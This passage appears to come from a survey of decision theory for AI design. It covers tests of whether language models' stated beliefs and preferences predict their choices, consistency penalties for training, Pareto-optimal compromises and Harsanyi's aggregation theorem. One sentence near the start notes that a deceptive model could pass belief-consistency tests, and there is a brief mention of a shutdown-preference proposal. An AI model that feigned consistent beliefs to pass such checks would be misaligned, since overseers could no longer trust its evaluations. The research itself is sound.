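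This happened in all 16 combinations of four models and four medical tasks. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, but by only 5% to 6% for the stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5. The models' decisions also mostly moved in the right direction as their stated probabilities rose, with one clear exception among the 16 combinations. Passing both tests would not prove that a model holds the beliefs it states because, as Yamin and colleagues note, a model capable of sophisticated deception could also pass them.

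*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models' decisions about whether to attempt paid tasks were approximately rational, given the chances of success the models stated. This test assumed only that more profit is better.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a harder test. They checked whether one number could predict a model's answers to many different questions. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they gave a model 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. They inferred a single degree of belief from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

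Many of the prompts posed the same decision in different words. A model might be told to act if the probability of an event was above one third, told that missing the event was twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that won 2 points if the event happened and lost 1 point if it did not. A model that maximizes expected points should use the same threshold of one third in all three versions. Weaker models often required more confidence when the decision was described as a bet. These differences had mostly disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model tested.

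Using the inferred beliefs, the researchers correctly ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases for the most capable models, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions remained accurate for versions of the question and subject areas not used in fitting. However, the beliefs were not fixed properties of a model. In a separate experiment with two models, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities for the same case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to follow first.

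The payoffs in these experiments came from the instructions, so Smolin and Wilder provide evidence that capable models have usable beliefs, but not that the models have stable utilities of their own. This may be the more useful result for a designer, who can state in a prompt how bad each kind of mistake is and expect a capable model to change its decisions roughly as expected-utility theory prescribes.

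### Whether models work for outcomes they prefer

A person who cares about an outcome usually tries to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven language models do the same. They first fitted utilities with the method that Mazeika and colleagues used. The outcomes were lives saved among people of various religions and nationalities, lives saved among various animal species, and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

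The models then entered a writing competition. They wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese to English. In the prompt, the researchers promised each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which piece was better without seeing the promises. The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could write better when they had a reason to.

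| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is statistically indistinguishable from chance, and no combination of model and task showed a reliable effect. Larger differences in utility did not produce one, and neither did letting the models reason first, which the researchers tried on the essays. The prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better writing than a competition with nothing at stake, but the plea for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations.

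Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured in this way are not desires that motivate a model, and so are not necessarily a safety concern. The claim about motivation is well supported for effort at writing tasks, but the claim about safety is less secure. Models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they do not ignore the consequences of their work. They may also act on their preferences when they choose between outcomes directly instead of deciding how hard to work. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their performance. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment left out the latest frontier models because of the cost.

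Developers can change the fitted utilities by retraining. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly, with language models playing people drawn from US census data, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give the assembly's answers. The model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But the training used the assembly's choices directly, so it did not need a utility function. The retrained model also did not follow its utilities more closely than before. Its answers to open questions matched its top-ranked option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%.

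### Representation theorems as training penalties

The studies so far use representation theorems to test finished models. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) proposes using them in training. If a theorem proves that behavior satisfies certain axioms exactly when some objective explains it, a developer can push a model toward having an objective without specifying which one. The developer invents choice problems, measures how badly the model's answers violate the axioms, and penalizes the violation. This requires no human ratings or correct answers, because it only compares the model's answers with one another.

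The simplest version uses a theorem about probabilities by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. He proved that stated probabilities are open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, if and only if they break the laws of probability.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and also 0.6 to no rain. It should then be willing to pay 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and the same for a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't. Someone sells it half a ticket of each kind, for 0.3 each. The model has paid 0.6, and exactly one of the half-tickets will pay 0.5, so it loses 0.1 in either case:

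rain: 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) + 0.5 × (0 − 0.6) = 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1

no rain: 0.5 × (0 − 0.6) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = −0.3 + 0.2 = −0.1

The penalty is the largest loss that anyone can guarantee the model will take on bets with stakes adding up to at most 1. Here that is 0.1. If the model lowers one of its probabilities to 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.05, and at 0.4 it disappears. With many related events, such as rain in Boston but not in New York, linear programming, a standard method, finds the worst set of bets. The developer does not need to know the weather, only how the events are logically related, which the developer knows from writing them.

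### Consistent purchases

For preferences, Andrews turns to a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967. It starts from a list of purchases at known prices. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on coffee and tea:

| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 coffees, 4 teas |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 coffees, 2 teas |

On Monday, the model spent $10 on its basket when it could have bought Tuesday's for $8, so it revealed a preference for Monday's basket. On Tuesday, it could have bought Monday's basket for $8, so it revealed the opposite preference. No utility function that rises with the amount of coffee and tea can explain both purchases.

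Afriat's theorem covers chains of such comparisons of any length. It proves that a finite list of purchases contains no contradiction of this kind if and only if some utility function that rises with the amount of every good explains every purchase. Without the requirement that utility rises, a function that gave every basket the same utility would fit any purchases.

One measures the size of a contradiction by counting a basket as affordable only if it costs less than some fraction of the budget, then lowering that fraction until the contradiction disappears. In the example, this happens at 0.8, so the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Andrews cites a 2023 study in which the fraction for GPT-3.5's choices was above 0.997, where 1 is perfect consistency. But the study used only two goods and a limited number of budgets, and contradictions are easier to find with more of both.

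### Beliefs and utilities together

A model could state consistent probabilities and make consistent purchases, but fail to combine the two. A theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito (2015) covers this case. It considers an agent that buys claims on future events, such as a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and gives a condition that the agent's purchases meet if and only if some probabilities and some concave utility function for money explain them. Concave means that an extra dollar is never worth more to the agent when it has more money.

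Suppose a model makes these two purchases:

| Budget | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $0.60 | $0.30 | 120 rain, 60 dry |
| $9 | $0.30 | $0.60 | 6 rain, 12 dry |

These purchases pass Afriat's test, because the model could not have afforded the larger one with $9. But in the first purchase, the model pays twice as much for a dollar in the rain as for a dollar in dry weather, even though it will have more money if it rains. With a concave utility function, that makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. By the same reasoning, the second purchase makes sense only if dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain, so no single probability of rain fits both purchases.

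The condition requires the product of the price ratios from such comparisons to be at most 1. In this example, the product is 2 × 2 = 4. Halving each ratio would reduce the product to 1, so the penalty Andrews proposes is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

### Why finite conditions are useful

Savage's theorem requires a ranking of every possible act, so no finite set of answers can confirm that an agent satisfies its postulates. Andrews's conditions apply to a finite list of answers, and a computer can check them in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the length of the list. The penalties also shrink gradually as the answers become more consistent, so they can measure progress during training. A developer can easily ask a model thousands of hypothetical questions, whereas people tire of answering them. A developer can also describe the same problem in several ways and count any difference in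 the answers as a violation, which addresses the kind of inconsistency that Ford and colleagues found.

Used this way, a representation theorem helps a designer train a model to satisfy the axioms by turning them into a quantity that training can reduce. *Revealed Rationality* proposes these penalties but does not report training a model with them. The closest work that Andrews cites uses other methods. Betz and Richardson (2023) made language models' probabilities more coherent by training the models on their own outputs. Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate a program that updates by Bayes' rule, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network to extract probabilities from a language model's internal representations, requiring the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add to 1.

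Andrews stresses that the penalties do not restrict which objective the model learns. In the weather example, probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 get a penalty of zero, and so do 0.99 and 0.01, regardless of the forecast. A model could even pass by ignoring the content of the questions. If it always divides its budget equally among the available goods or tickets, it satisfies both Afriat's condition and Echenique and Saito's, because a maximizer with a suitable utility function would do the same. Developers would still need other training signals to make the model's beliefs accurate and its goals acceptable.

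The penalties also apply only to the problems the developer thinks to pose. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions and testing for consistency within that role. A model that passed in every role could still have a different utility function in each.

Choosing the axioms is also a substantive decision. Savage's axioms and Echenique and Saito's condition exclude ambiguity aversion, which some people may want in a system that faces real uncertainty. Andrews points out that weaker sets of axioms permit it. One such set describes an agent that considers several possible probabilities and prepares for the worst. Similarly, a developer who wanted the preferential gaps in Thornley's proposal would have to exempt choices between shutdown times from any penalty for inconsistent answers, because the proposal relies on the agent making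 those choices at random.

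## Weighted sums as a description of any efficient compromise

The theorems so far describe a single agent. Many AI systems act for several people who want different things, and even one person usually has several aims that conflict. A common proposal is to build a machine that maximizes a weighted sum of the parties' utilities, with fixed weights. One argument for this is that every efficient compromise already maximizes such a sum. A compromise is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if no available alternative is better for one party and worse for none.

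### The theorem and its proof

Suppose Alice and Bob share a robot and must agree on its policy. Let u₁ be Alice's expected utility under a policy and u₂ Bob's. Suppose also that they can mix policies at random, which means that the robot flips a coin once, at the start, and follows one policy or the other from then on. The coin can have any odds. Then for every Pareto optimal policy there are weights w₁ and w₂, neither of them negative and not both zero, such that no available policy has a higher value of

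w₁u₁ + w₂u₂

The proof is easiest to follow on a graph where each available policy is a point, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. A coin flip between two policies gives a point on the straight line between them. The points therefore fill a region without dents or holes, called a convex set.

If P is the point for a Pareto optimal policy, the region contains no point above P, to its right, or both, because such a point would be better for one party and no worse for the other. These excluded points form a convex quarter of the plane with its corner at P. Since the region is also convex and the two sets touch only at P, a straight line through P separates them. The line can't slope upward, because it would then cut through the excluded quarter, so it slopes downward or is horizontal or vertical. Along any such line, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ is constant for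 some non-negative weights. The total is higher only on the side of the excluded quarter, so no available policy has a higher total than P.

The slope of the line gives the weights. If Bob's utility falls by 2 along the line for every 1 that Alice's rises, Alice's weight is twice Bob's.

With three parties, a plane replaces the line. *Appendix to: A fungibility theorem* gives a proof for any finite number of parties. It also includes the caveat that the theorem doesn't guarantee that a Pareto optimal policy exists, although one does if the region is bounded and includes its edge. The complete class theorem has essentially the same proof, with possible circumstances in place of parties.

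The random mixing is essential. Suppose the robot has only three policies, worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) to Alice and Bob, and can't choose among them at random. The third is Pareto optimal, but no choice of weights gives it the highest total. Its total is 4(w₁ + w₂), while the better of the other two always scores at least 5(w₁ + w₂). If the robot can flip a fair coin to choose between the first two, the expected values are (5, 5), so (4, 4) is no longer Pareto optimal.

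### Ties and zero weights

In the same example, equal weights give every mixture of (10, 0) and (0, 10) a total of 10. With any other weights, one of the two extremes has the highest total. So the even compromise (5, 5) maximizes a weighted sum, as the theorem requires, but a machine that maximizes this sum could also give everything to Alice. Such ties occur wherever the edge of the region is flat.

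Zero weights cause a different problem. Suppose Bob's weight is zero and two policies are worth (10, 2) and (10, 6). Both maximize the weighted sum, but the first is not Pareto optimal, because the second is better for Bob and no worse for Alice. The converse of the theorem therefore holds only if both weights are positive, or if we weaken the standard to exclude a policy only when some alternative is better for everybody.

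Requiring positive weights guarantees Pareto optimality but can exclude some Pareto optimal policies. Suppose the edge of the region is a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The point (1, 0) is Pareto optimal, since every other policy is worse for Alice. But if Bob's weight is even a tenth of Alice's, the weighted sum is highest at about (0.995, 0.100).

*Characterizing Pareto Optima* (Che, Kim and colleagues, 2020) shows that an option is Pareto optimal if and only if it survives some sequence of rounds of maximization, with no more rounds than there are parties. The first round keeps the options that maximize one weighted sum, the next keeps those among them that maximize another, and so on. Weights can be zero in the early rounds but must all be positive in the last. In the quarter-circle example, the first round counts only Alice's utility and leaves (1, 0). If all the options are mixtures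 of a finite list of policies, the region has corners and flat edges but no curves, and one round with positive weights is enough.

### The fungibility argument

In the LessWrong post *A fungibility theorem*, Nisan (2013) used the theorem to argue that people have a reason to become expected-utility maximizers. Nisan points out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't give them such a reason, and that a person with cyclic preferences who adopts a utility function will have to act against at least one of those preferences.

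Nisan treats one person's values as the parties. These might include the welfare of yourself, your family, and all mammals, and the survival of civilization. Suppose you can put a number on each and want more of each, other things being equal. If your policy for the rest of your life doesn't maximize any weighted sum of these numbers, the theorem implies that it isn't Pareto optimal, meaning some other policy does better on at least one value and no worse on the rest. Assuming that the region includes its edge, one such policy maximizes a weighted sum. You can therefore adopt suitable weights without sacrificing any of your values. Unlike the economist John Harsanyi's better-known theorem about weighted sums, this argument doesn't assume that the overall ranking satisfies the VNM axioms.

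The ratio between two weights works as an exchange rate. Suppose that on Monday you spend an hour to save $10, and on Tuesday you spend $50 to save an hour. You end up with the same amount of free time but $40 less than if you had done neither. If you had put a single price on an hour of your time, you would have avoided at least one of these choices. Nisan also concludes that small donors have good reason not to split their gifts among charities.

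The argument depends on which values go on the list. One commenter imagined someone who needs both food and water to survive and values each separately. One option provides 100 units of both, enough for about 100 days. The other is a coin flip between 1,000 units of food with no water and 1,000 units of water with no food. The coin flip averages 500 units of each, so it is better on both values, but the person dies after a day. Nisan replied that the theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that a person cares about the expected amount of each value when the others stay fixed. Someone with three units of water and no food would rather have three units of food than a 50% chance of seven. A designer could make the same mistake by scoring a delivery robot separately on speed and reliability if a fast delivery to the wrong house is worthless.

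A preference for fairness can also violate the assumptions. If there is one piece of candy left, you might prefer flipping a coin for it to giving it to either Alice or Bob outright. If values depend only on who gets the candy, no weighted sum of them can rank the coin flip above both alternatives, because a mixture never scores higher than the better of its two options. Another commenter suggested counting the coin flip as part of the outcome. But the proof requires a random mixture of policies to be worth the average of those policies, and this may no longer hold if the coin flip counts. Nisan rules this out by assuming that no value depends on the source of randomness.

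### Weights that come after the choice

In the comments on Nisan's post, Wei Dai raised a more basic objection about where the weights come from. The theorem provides weights for one compromise on one set of options. But people can follow a procedure that chooses from any set of options they face. Even if the procedure always chooses a Pareto optimal option, there may be no single pair of weights that matches all its choices.

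Wei Dai's example is Nash bargaining, which John Nash proposed in 1950. It selects the option with the highest product of the two parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. Suppose Alice and Bob's robot has one spare hour a day. If they can't agree how to divide the hour, the robot stays idle, which is worth 0 to both. On an ordinary day the whole hour is worth 1 to whoever gets it, so the possible divisions give Alice u₁ and Bob u₂, where u₁ + u₂ = 1. When Alice has urgent work, the whole hour is worth 4 to her and still 1 to Bob, so u₁/4 + u₂ = 1.

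If Alice gets a share s of the hour, the product of their gains is s(1 − s) on an ordinary day and 4s(1 − s) on an urgent one. Both are highest when s is one half, so Nash bargaining always divides the hour equally.

| | Ordinary day | Urgent day |
|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining | (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 0.5) |
| Weights that match it | 1:1 | 1:4 |
| Choice with weights 1:1 | Every division ties | (4, 0) |
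| Choice with weights 1:4 | (0, 1) | Every division ties |

Each compromise maximizes a weighted sum, but the weights differ. A robot that used the first day's 1:1 weights on an urgent day would give Alice the whole hour. Alice and Bob can find the right weights for an urgent day only by working out the compromise first, and even with those weights, every division of the hour has the same weighted sum.

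Wei Dai compared two ways of building a machine that carries out such a compromise. The designer could work out the compromise, calculate the matching weights and give them to an expected-utility maximizer, which would then repeat the work of finding the compromise. Or the designer could program the machine to bargain and carry out the result. *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, by Diffractor, another LessWrong writer, likewise describes how to work out from the outcome alone how much each party matters. In this use, the weights only summarize a decision the parties have already made.

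### Agreeing before the options are known

Nisan replied that Alice and Bob shouldn't treat each day separately. If they know how likely each kind of day is, they can agree on a policy for all days in advance. The theorem then applies to the policy as a whole, and bargaining separately each day is wasteful.

Suppose the two kinds of day are equally likely. Bargaining day by day gives Alice an average of (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25 and Bob (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5. If they instead agree that Bob gets the whole hour on ordinary days, and that on urgent days Alice gets 54 minutes and Bob gets 6, the payoffs are (0, 1) on ordinary days and (3.6, 0.1) on urgent ones, for an average of (1.8, 0.55). Both are better off because Alice gives up time on ordinary days, when an hour is worth the same to each of them, and gets most of it on urgent days, when an hour is worth four times as much to her as to Bob. The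 committee that shared pizzas in *Why Not Subagents?* gained from its contract in a similar way.

They could also apply Nash bargaining once, to the average gains from the whole policy. Bob then gets every ordinary hour and Alice every urgent one, for average gains of 2 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob. Fixed weights of 1 for Alice and 2 for Bob select exactly this policy, without ties, because an ordinary hour scores 2 if Bob gets it and 1 if Alice does, while an urgent hour scores 4 if Alice gets it and 2 if Bob does. Once Alice and Bob have given the robot these weights, it can assign each hour without further bargaining.

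Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, studied rules that choose a compromise from any convex set of utilities. A rule is linear if the parties get the same average utilities whether they agree before or after the uncertainty is resolved. Nash bargaining isn't linear, since it gives (2, 0.5) if they agree before and (1.25, 0.5) if they agree after. Myerson proved that a rule that is linear and always Pareto optimal must maximize a weighted sum with fixed weights. Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) showed that the rules for two people that are linear and meet the weaker standard of efficiency are exactly those that maximize a weighted sum and break ties in a way they call egalitarian.

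Wei Dai was not fully convinced, because the weights still depend on how likely each set of options is. If only 10% of days are urgent, Nash bargaining over the whole policy gives Alice and Bob 0.65 each, which corresponds to weights of 1:1. If 90% are urgent, it gives Alice 2 and Bob 0.5, which corresponds to weights of 1:4. Alice and Bob care about the same things in both cases, so the weights can't measure only how much each of them matters. Nisan agreed that the weights depend on a forecast as well as on values. The two also agreed that a machine whose policy maximizes a weighted sum need not calculate one. If ordinary and urgent days are equally likely, the machine can simply follow the rule "Bob on ordinary days, Alice on urgent days".

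So the theorem constrains a designer who knows the options and their probabilities in advance. In this example, it excludes day-by-day bargaining, which somebody could easily have built. But it doesn't help the designer choose among the Pareto optimal policies, which include giving Alice every hour forever. The parties must also stick to the agreement, even on urgent days, when Bob gets nothing and would rather bargain again.

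Pareto optimality is also not always worth insisting on. Another commenter compared three options that score (100, 0), (99.99, 50) and (99.98, 45) on two values. The third isn't Pareto optimal, because the second beats it on both values. Yet most people would choose the third over the first, which is Pareto optimal. When algorithms can't reliably find the second option, one that usually finds the third may be better than one that always finds a Pareto optimal option but often picks the first.

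### Parties who disagree about the facts

In the examples so far, everybody agreed on the probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies two parties who don't, such as a couple buying a household robot or two countries deciding whether to build a powerful AI system together. If the countries can't agree on a policy for the system, they may build separate ones and race each other, which leaves less time to make them safe. Critch wanted to make joint ownership more attractive.

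Suppose Alice and Bob's robot is about to divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice is 90% sure that it will look red to the robot and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Consider a policy that in effect settles a bet about the color, giving the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 and so does Bob, while splitting the cake equally would give each only 20.

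No fixed weights on their utilities produce this policy. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, then giving the cake to Alice scores 30r, sharing it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), whatever the color. The robot always shares the cake if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, always gives it all to Alice if r is higher, and always gives it all to Bob if r is lower. At exactly 1/3, sharing ties with giving Bob the whole cake. The robot could break the tie according to the color, but Alice would still never get more than half. Likewise, at exactly 2/3, Bob would never get more than half. So every policy that fixed weights can produce gives at least one of them an expected utility of 20 or less.

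### How priority shifts

This doesn't contradict the theorem about Pareto optimal policies. Mixing two policies still averages their expected utilities when each party uses its own probabilities, so every Pareto optimal policy still maximizes a weighted sum. But it is a sum of the two parties' own expectations at the start, before the robot has observed anything:

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

E₁ is an average according to Alice's beliefs and E₂ according to Bob's. To see what the robot should do after it observes something, split each expectation by what the robot might observe first. The contribution of an observation o is

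w₁P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o]

where P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that Alice and Bob gave to o. The robot can choose its action separately for each observation, so it gets the highest total by maximizing each contribution separately. After observing o, then, the weights are no longer w₁ and w₂ but w₁P₁(o) and w₂P₂(o).

In the cake example, suppose the weights start out equal and the cake looks red. If we drop the common factor of one half, giving the cake to Alice scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, sharing it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20, and giving it to Bob scores 0.1 × 30 = 3, so the robot gives it to Alice.

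With many steps, the robot repeats the same calculation at each one, multiplying each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to the latest observation, given the earlier observations and the robot's own actions. Suppose the weights start equal, and Alice gave the first observation a probability of 0.9 while Bob gave it 0.3. The new weights are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, or 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling so that they add up to 1. If Alice gave the next observation a probability of 0.2 and Bob gave it 0.6, the weights become equal again.

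Critch proved that a policy is Pareto optimal (in the weaker sense that no alternative is better for both parties) if and only if, for some starting weights, its action at every step maximizes the weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities, with the weights updated in this way. The condition is recursive and works backwards from the last step, because the value of an action depends on what the robot will do later. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, each update multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio never changes and a fixed weighted sum is enough.

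The updating is mathematically the same as Bayes' rule. It is as if a coin flip before the start decided both whose beliefs describe the world and whose utility function is the right one to maximize. The weights are then the probabilities of the two results, given what the robot has observed. Critch calls this coin a fiction. The coin links being right about the facts to being right about values, which people usually keep separate.

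The theorem also implies that the robot must judge what is good for Bob by Bob's beliefs, even after Alice's beliefs have predicted better. It can't combine everything into one best forecast and use that for both of them.

This result constrains design more than the original theorem does. A fixed weighted sum of utilities is an obvious way to build a shared system, and Critch's theorem excludes it in cases like the cake. But the constraint applies only if the parties want a policy that is Pareto optimal according to their own beliefs, and that isn't always a good idea. Alice and Bob can't both be right about the cake. If the true chance of red is 50%, the bet gives each of them an average of 15, which is less than they would each get by sharing.

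### What the theorem assumes

Critch assumes that both parties know the policy and each other's beliefs, and that neither wants to change their mind after learning what the other thinks. The last assumption is unrealistic if Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, because Alice should then learn from Bob's beliefs instead of betting against them. Alice might offer Bob a higher starting weight in exchange for the information.

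The theorem also takes the starting weights as given. Ignoring Bob is Pareto optimal, but Bob would never agree to it, and each party will reject any policy worse for them than no deal. Choosing weights may not settle which policy to adopt, since a flat edge can contain some policies that both would accept and others that one would refuse. Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions very slightly so that the edge curves and each pair of weights selects one point.

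The machine also has to find out what the parties believe and want, and they may have reasons to mislead it. Alice could exaggerate how well she would do without a deal, or how much the machine's decisions affect her. She could also lie about probabilities, but overstating the chance of red means understating the chance of green, so she would gain priority if the cake looks red and lose it if the cake looks green. A conference reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 follow-up paper, thought this removed the problem of cheating about beliefs, since the parties benefit from providing a model that predicts well. Critch's original paper leaves that problem open. Another reviewer doubted that people could state their beliefs precisely enough, and thought they would often prefer a fair deal to an unfair one that is Pareto optimal.

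### Later versions and an experiment

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) give a simpler version of the recursion. They define Pareto optimality in the usual, stricter way, so their theorem needs positive weights, for the reason given earlier about Bob's zero weight. They also apply the result to contracts. An efficient contract between people with different beliefs will tend to settle bets between them, whether or not they notice. Critch and Russell suggest that making these bets explicit could lead to contracts both sides prefer.

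The 2018 follow-up by Desai, Critch and Russell, *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested a simple agent of this kind on a grid that represents a frozen lake. The first party wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move works as intended. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes one move in five slips in an unintended direction.

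In the first run, no moves slipped. The agent initially headed for goal 2 but turned toward goal 1 after eight successful moves. The first party had given each success a probability of 1 and the second had given it 0.8, so each success multiplied the ratio of the first party's weight to the second's by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight successes, the ratio was about six times its starting value.

In the second run, moves could slip, and the first one did. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. Later updates could only multiply that zero, so the first party could never have regained influence, however well it predicted. Anyone who enters such an agreement therefore has reason to avoid claiming certainty.

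Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing party's expected reward during each run by simulating the rest of the run according to that party's beliefs. In the first run, the second party thought the agent had a good chance of reaching goal 2 until the agent turned, and then the party's expected reward fell sharply. At that point it might be tempted to withdraw from the agreement. Both parties had reason to accept the policy at the start, but the losing party no longer has that reason once the agent has settled the bet, so a shared system of this kind also needs a way to hold the parties to their agreement.

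## What a weighted sum of people's utilities measures

Alice and Bob could find fixed weights for their robot only after forecasting its options and choosing a compromise. Harsanyi's theorem about weighted sums starts from a group that ranks every lottery, as a single agent would. If the group also respects unanimity, its ranking maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with the same weights for every choice. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a LessWrong post, concludes from a version of this theorem that a friendly AI should maximize such a sum. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.)

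### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered a fixed group of people and a fixed set of outcomes. Each person ranks all lotteries over the outcomes, and so does the group. The theorem has three conditions:

- Each person's preferences satisfy the VNM axioms.
- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
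- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

Choose any VNM utility functions for the n people and for the group. Write u₁(L) for the first person's expected utility from lottery L, and U(L) for the group's. Then there are numbers a₁ to aₙ and b such that, for every lottery L,

U(L) = a₁u₁(L) + a₂u₂(L) + … + aₙuₙ(L) + b

Pareto indifference alone allows negative weights, because a group that always wanted the opposite of what its members wanted would still satisfy it. Positive weights require a stronger condition, strong Pareto. If everyone ranks L at least as high as M, the group must too, and if anyone also strictly prefers L, the group must strictly prefer L. The weights are unique unless one person's utility is a weighted sum of the others', plus a constant. If two people have the same utility function, for example,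 only the sum of their weights matters.

An example shows how the proof works. Suppose an hour of the robot's help is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other person, and an idle robot is worth 0 to both. The group assigns utility 3 to helping Alice, 2 to helping Bob and 0 to idleness. Now add a clean kitchen, worth 0.4 to each of them. Alice and Bob are both indifferent between the clean kitchen and a lottery with a 40% chance of help for Alice, a 40% chance of help for Bob and a 20% chance of idleness. By Pareto indifference, the group must be indifferent too, so the clean kitchen is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2 to the group, which is 3 times Alice's utility plus 2 times Bob's. In general, Pareto indifference makes the group's utility depend only on the members' expected utilities, and the VNM axioms make the group's utility for a lottery the probability-weighted average of its utilities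 for the outcomes. A function of the members' utilities that preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant.

The theorem excludes some systems that a designer might well build. One is the robot that bargained anew each day, because no fixed weights matched its choices. Another maximizes the expected utility of whoever ends up worst off. It would choose the clean kitchen, which gives the worse-off person a utility of 0.4, over a coin flip between helping Alice and helping Bob, which always leaves one of them with 0. But Alice and Bob both prefer the coin flip, which is worth 0.5 to each.

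For Harsanyi's theorem to work, unanimity has to cover indifference: if everyone is indifferent between two options, the group must be too. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) uses the theorem to argue that someone who cares about both fairness and accuracy should score an algorithm by a weighted sum of the two. It also notes that the sum need not follow if the overall ranking has to agree with the measures only when they all strictly favor the same option. Suppose the robot can clean Alice's room, paint the fence red or paint it blue. Alice wants only a clean room, and Bob wants only a painted fence, in either color. Alice and Bob never both strictly prefer one lottery over these options to another, so the weaker condition never applies. The group could then strongly prefer blue to red, even though any weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities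 scores the two colors equally.

### Weights and scales

A weight of 1,000 for Alice and 1 for Bob satisfies every condition of the theorem. Equal weights have no clear meaning, because different people's VNM utilities have no common unit. If we multiply Alice's utilities by 10 and divide her weight by 10, the group's ranking stays the same. By rescaling each person's utilities this way, we can make all the positive weights equal to 1.

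Harsanyi regarded the theorem as a defense of utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends most of this interpretation but accepts that the theorem supports at most a weighted version of utilitarianism.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) adds axioms that fix the weights. One of them, anonymity, requires that swapping people's preferences leave the group's ranking unchanged. The resulting rule gives each person's worst option a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, then adds up the utilities. Depending on which set of axioms is used, the best and worst come from the options currently available or from everything possible in the setting.

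The outcomes we use to scale utilities can change which option wins, as in an example that Peitler and Schlag borrow. Under option x, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. If we scale utilities to these two options alone, losing one toy counts as much as dying, so x wins by 4 to 1. If the scale also includes possible outcomes in which each of the other children dies, 1,000 toys are worth almost as much to them as 1,001. Option y then wins, with a score of nearly 5 against 4 for x.

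Even the wider scale treats everyone as having the same amount at stake. A designer may not want to assume this about a service that one user depends on and another barely notices.

### Whether the utilities measure well-being

The economist Amartya Sen objected to Harsanyi's interpretation on different grounds. He called the result "primarily a representation theorem", as Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. VNM utilities predict choices between lotteries, but the theorem doesn't show that they measure how well people's lives go.

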